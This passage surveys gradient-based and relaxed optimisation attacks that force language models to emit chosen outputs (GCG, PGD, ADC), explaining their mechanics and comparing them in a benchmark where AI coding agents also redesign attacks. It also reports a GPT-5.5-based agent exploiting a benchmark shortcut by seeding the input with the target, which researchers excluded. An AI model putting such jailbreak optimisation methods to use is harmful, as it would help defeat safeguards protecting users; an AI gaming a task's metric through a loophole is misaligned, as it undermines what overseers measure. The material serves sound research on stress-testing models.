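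DiscreteZOO narrowly had the highest success rate under constraints on a second dataset, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another. It reached 21.2% with 26.9 queries, compared with 19.9% with 7.2 queries for greedy search. Berger and colleagues conclude that the victim models were also too easy to fool for such tests to distinguish between search methods. Tests of a relaxed attack on these datasets would have the same problem.

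### Forcing a language model's output

Attacks on language models can pose a harder optimisation problem with a clear measure of success. The attacker chooses some of the input tokens, x, so that the model continues with a given target sequence t₁, …, t_T. The loss is

−(1/T) Σᵢ log p(tᵢ | x, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁).

A loss of 0.69 means that the model gives the target tokens an average probability (geometric mean) of 50%. A loss of 4.4 corresponds to about 1.2%, and a loss of 12 to about 1 in 160,000.

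Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) is the standard method for this problem. In its usual configuration, each step computes one gradient, uses it to shortlist replacement tokens, tests 512 sequences that each make one replacement sampled from the shortlist, and keeps the best. A relaxed attack needs much less computation per step because it uses a single gradient to change the weights at every position. But Guo and colleagues' relaxation, which had worked well on classifiers, was far less effective than GCG when other researchers applied it to chatbots.

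Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent*, used the method that Geisler and Günnemann had earlier applied to graph edges. After each gradient step, PGD projects the weights onto the simplex and then limits their entropy. It also picks the token with the largest weight at each position, computes the loss of the resulting sequence, and keeps the best sequence so far. If it finds no better sequence for a while, it restarts from the best one.

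PGD also relaxes the length of the sequence. Each token i gets a number mᵢ between 0 and 1, and the attack adds log(mᵢmⱼ) to the attention score between tokens i and j. Attention takes the exponential of these scores, so the addition multiplies the unnormalised attention by mᵢmⱼ. If mᵢ is 0.5 and all the others are 1, token i gets half as much weight from the other tokens before normalisation. If mᵢ is 0, it gets no weight from them, which effectively removes it from the sequence.

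On a 7-billion-parameter model, PGD took 28.2 steps per second for each prompt and GCG took 0.3. After a minute, 87% of PGD's attempts were successful according to a pattern-matching test, compared with 83% of GCG's and 40% of those using Guo and colleagues' relaxation. The setup somewhat favored PGD, which Geisler and colleagues ran on 25 prompts in parallel, dividing the time among them. They also describe a random search over 128 settings for PGD but none for GCG, and they did this tuning on half of the test prompts.

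The simplex projection seems to matter most. In the example Geisler and colleagues show, it cut the options at each position from about 65,000 to about 10 without a separate rule for making the weights sparse. The average loss was 0.092 with neither the entropy limit nor the flexible length, 0.085 with the flexible length alone, and 0.078 with both. The standard errors were around 0.01, so these gains could be due to chance. The researchers also report that the attack sometimes needs many steps to improve on its best rounded sequence, and that good discrete sequences appear to be much harder to find than good relaxed ones.

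### Gradual sparsification

*Efficient LLM Jailbreak via Adaptive Dense-to-sparse Constrained Optimization* (Hu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) found that rounding freely optimised weights at the end of the optimisation makes the loss rise sharply. The optimised weights are usually spread over many tokens, which puts them far from every vertex. Equal weights on 100 tokens are 0.99 from the nearest vertex, while weights of 0.9 and 0.1 on two tokens are only 0.14 away.

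Their attack, ADC, therefore limits how many tokens may have a non-zero weight at each position, and tightens the limit as the attack succeeds. If w is the number of target tokens that the model currently predicts wrongly, each position keeps its

S = exp(w)

largest weights. With ten wrong predictions, S is about 22,000, which is hardly a restriction for a vocabulary of 32,000. With five it is 148, with one it is 2.7, and with none it is 1, so every position holds a single token.

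When S is not a whole number, ADC rounds it up at some positions, chosen at random, and down at the others. With 20 positions and S = 2.7, 14 positions keep three tokens and six keep two. The limit can also loosen again. If dropping tokens makes the model mispredict part of the target, w rises and the next steps may use more tokens.

ADC keeps the S largest weights at a position, sets any negative ones to zero, and divides the rest by their sum. This is simpler than projecting onto the simplex. For weights of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 with S = 2, ADC returns about (0.64, 0.36, 0), while projection returns (0.7, 0.3, 0).

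Hu and colleagues avoid the softmax function because their weights are sparse, and a softmax makes very small weights hard to increase. If a softmax produces the weights, the slope of the loss with respect to a token's score is proportional to the token's weight. A token with a weight of 0.0001 then barely responds to the gradient, even if it would be useful, and a token that the attack has removed can hardly return. In ADC, the gradient acts on the weight itself, so a removed token can come back in a single step. Exponentiated gradient updates also multiply by the current weight. Biswas, Nishino and colleagues (2025) apply these updates to tokens in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attack on Large Language Models*, but their convergence proof does not cover the version they recommend, which uses the Adam optimiser.

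ADC uses a large step size and strong momentum, which carry the weights past poor local optima, and it runs from 16 independent random starts. Hu and colleagues note that the large steps slow ADC down once the loss is low, so they combine it with GCG to make it more efficient.

ADC uses 16 starts to match GCG's computation. Each step takes one forward pass for the mixture, one backward pass, and one forward pass to test the rounded sequence. If a backward pass counts as one forward pass, 16 starts of 5,000 steps take 240,000 passes, 93% of the 257,000 that GCG takes for 500 steps. (The paper prints a figure ten times as high for GCG, but the 93% fits only the lower one.) If a backward pass counts as two forward passes, which is more common, ADC takes 320,000 passes, 24% more than GCG.

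### A benchmark with equal computation

*Claudini* (Panfilov et al., 2026) compared 33 earlier attacks on one task. The attacker chooses all 15 input tokens to make the model output a target of ten tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary. Since the target is meaningless, a method cannot do well by exploiting what the model would naturally write. Each attack may use up to 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations. By the benchmark's formula, that is about 290,000 forward passes for a model with 7 billion parameters, enough for roughly 550 steps of GCG or 4,500 steps of ADC with 16 starts.

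The formula counts backward passes in the more common way, which suits training. An attacker needs gradients only for the input, not the model's parameters, so the actual computation for a backward pass is closer to that of one forward pass. The benchmark therefore counts about a third more computation per step of a relaxed attack than Hu and colleagues do, while the count for a step of GCG is nearly the same.

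The table gives the average loss on held-out targets, so lower numbers mean stronger attacks. "Snapping" means the attack replaces continuous embeddings with the nearest real tokens before computing each gradient.

| Method | Type | Qwen-2.5-7B | Llama-2-7B | Gemma-7B | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3-8B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-GCG-LSGM | Gradient-guided | 4.05 | 3.41 | 4.38 | 2.15 | 2.15 | 3.23 |
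| GCG | Gradient-guided | 7.62 | 4.15 | 5.04 | 1.78 | 3.55 | 4.43 |
| PGD | Relaxed | 7.12 | 3.54 | 6.04 | 1.88 | 3.64 | 4.44 |
| ADC | Relaxed | 8.62 | 6.63 | 4.25 | 0.27 | 2.57 | 4.47 |
| GBDA (Guo et al.) | Relaxed, Gumbel-softmax | 11.17 | 12.15 | 13.36 | 7.08 | 11.31 | 11.01 |
| PEZ | Relaxed, snapping | 11.98 | 10.86 | 17.12 | 3.66 | 12.45 | 11.21 |
| RAILS | Gradient-free | 12.71 | 11.11 | 17.37 | 13.34 | 10.52 | 13.01 |
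| BoN | Gradient-free | 15.39 | 13.59 | 20.62 | 16.63 | 12.42 | 15.73 |
| COLD-Attack | Relaxed, with noise | 18.11 | 14.61 | 24.88 | 18.14 | 13.08 | 17.77 |
| I-GCG, tuned | Gradient-guided | 2.24 | 3.16 | 3.27 | 1.86 | 2.01 | 2.51 |
| ADC, tuned | Relaxed | 5.24 | 10.89 | 7.02 | 1.27 | 5.74 | 6.03 |
| Agent-designed ADC variant | Relaxed | 0.27 | 4.49 | 2.33 | 1.41 | 0.77 | 1.85 |

GCG, PGD and ADC tied on average, so the speed advantage that Geisler and colleagues measured did not lead to lower losses here. They measured time on a graphics card, which can process many prompts in parallel, and their targets were ordinary phrases. Seven refinements of GCG scored better than all three.

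Other relaxations did far worse than PGD and ADC, and COLD-Attack came last. Its low rank is weak evidence against the method, because Panfilov and colleagues removed every part of the methods that does not serve the plain token-forcing loss. They dropped the term that keeps COLD-Attack's text fluent, which is central to its purpose, and the extra weight PGD puts on the first target token. They also made BoN use the loss instead of a judge's verdict. Panfilov and colleagues say a poor score here doesn't mean a method is weak at the task it was designed for.

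The task is hard for gradient-free methods. With 15 positions and a vocabulary of 150,000, there are over two million possible single replacements. The budget allows tests of only about an eighth of them, while a gradient ranks them all in one pass.

ADC's loss varied widely across models. On Gemma-2-2B, its loss of 0.27 was the lowest of any method in the benchmark, but on Qwen its loss of 8.62 was higher than GCG's. Panfilov and colleagues then tuned 25 methods by automatically searching 100 settings for each, using Qwen alone. The best settings lowered ADC's loss on Qwen to 5.24 but raised it on the other four models, for an average of 6.03. GCG's loss fell on all five models, from an average of 4.43 to 3.26. At least for these two attacks, the relaxed attack, ADC, depended much more on settings that suit a particular model.

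### Redesigning ADC

Panfilov and colleagues also let AI coding agents modify the attacks. An agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 could read the code and results of all the earlier methods, write a new version, test it and repeat. It ran 100 experiments, moving from Qwen to Llama-2 and then to Gemma-7B when progress stalled. Its best versions were variants of ADC and had an average loss of 1.85, compared with 2.51 for the best tuned version of an earlier method.

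The comparison favours the agent somewhat, because it worked with three models and the automatic tuning used only one. But the agent's variant also had lower losses on the two models that neither had used, at 1.41 and 0.77 against 1.86 and 2.01. On Llama-2 its loss was 4.49, worse than both the automatically tuned method and the original GCG.

One of the variant's two main differences from ADC is that it sums the losses of the parallel starts instead of averaging them, so the number of starts doesn't affect how each one moves. With an average, doubling the number of starts halves the gradient each one receives, and the attacker has to adjust the step size whenever that number changes.

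The other change comes from I-GCG. A transformer passes its signal through each layer and along skip connections that bypass it. During the backward pass, the variant shrinks the gradient at the normalisation layers, which gives more weight to the skip connections. The result is no longer the true gradient of the loss, but it guides the attack better. Tang and colleagues similarly found that, with recommenders, a partly unrolled gradient sometimes beat the exact one. A second agent, based on Kimi K2.6, arrived at the same combination in a separate run and reached a loss of 0.24 on held-out Qwen targets. Both agents started from the same library of methods, so their agreement is not fully independent.

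When the agent replaced ADC's mixtures with a straight-through estimator and a falling temperature, the loss on Qwen was 11.90, about the level of a uniform guess. This was a single untuned attempt, but PEZ, which also computes its gradients at real tokens, also did poorly, averaging 11.21 over five models. GCG uses such gradients too but gets much better results, likely in part because it tests hundreds of replacements before accepting one. Replacing ADC's sparsity rule with one based on the entropy at each position also failed, giving a loss of 12.13 in a single untuned attempt.

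An agent based on GPT-5.5 noticed that the input was longer than the target, so it could start the attack from an input that already contained the target. This gave a loss of 0.04 on held-out Qwen targets. Panfilov and colleagues excluded the result because the shortcut does not improve the optimiser, but it shows that inputs with almost no loss exist for these targets. The original versions of GCG, PGD and ADC, with losses between 7 and 9 on Qwen, therefore missed nearly all of the possible gain. For PGD and ADC, the benchmark gives the loss only after rounding, so the results do not show how much of the shortfall arose in the relaxed optimisation and how much in the return to real tokens.
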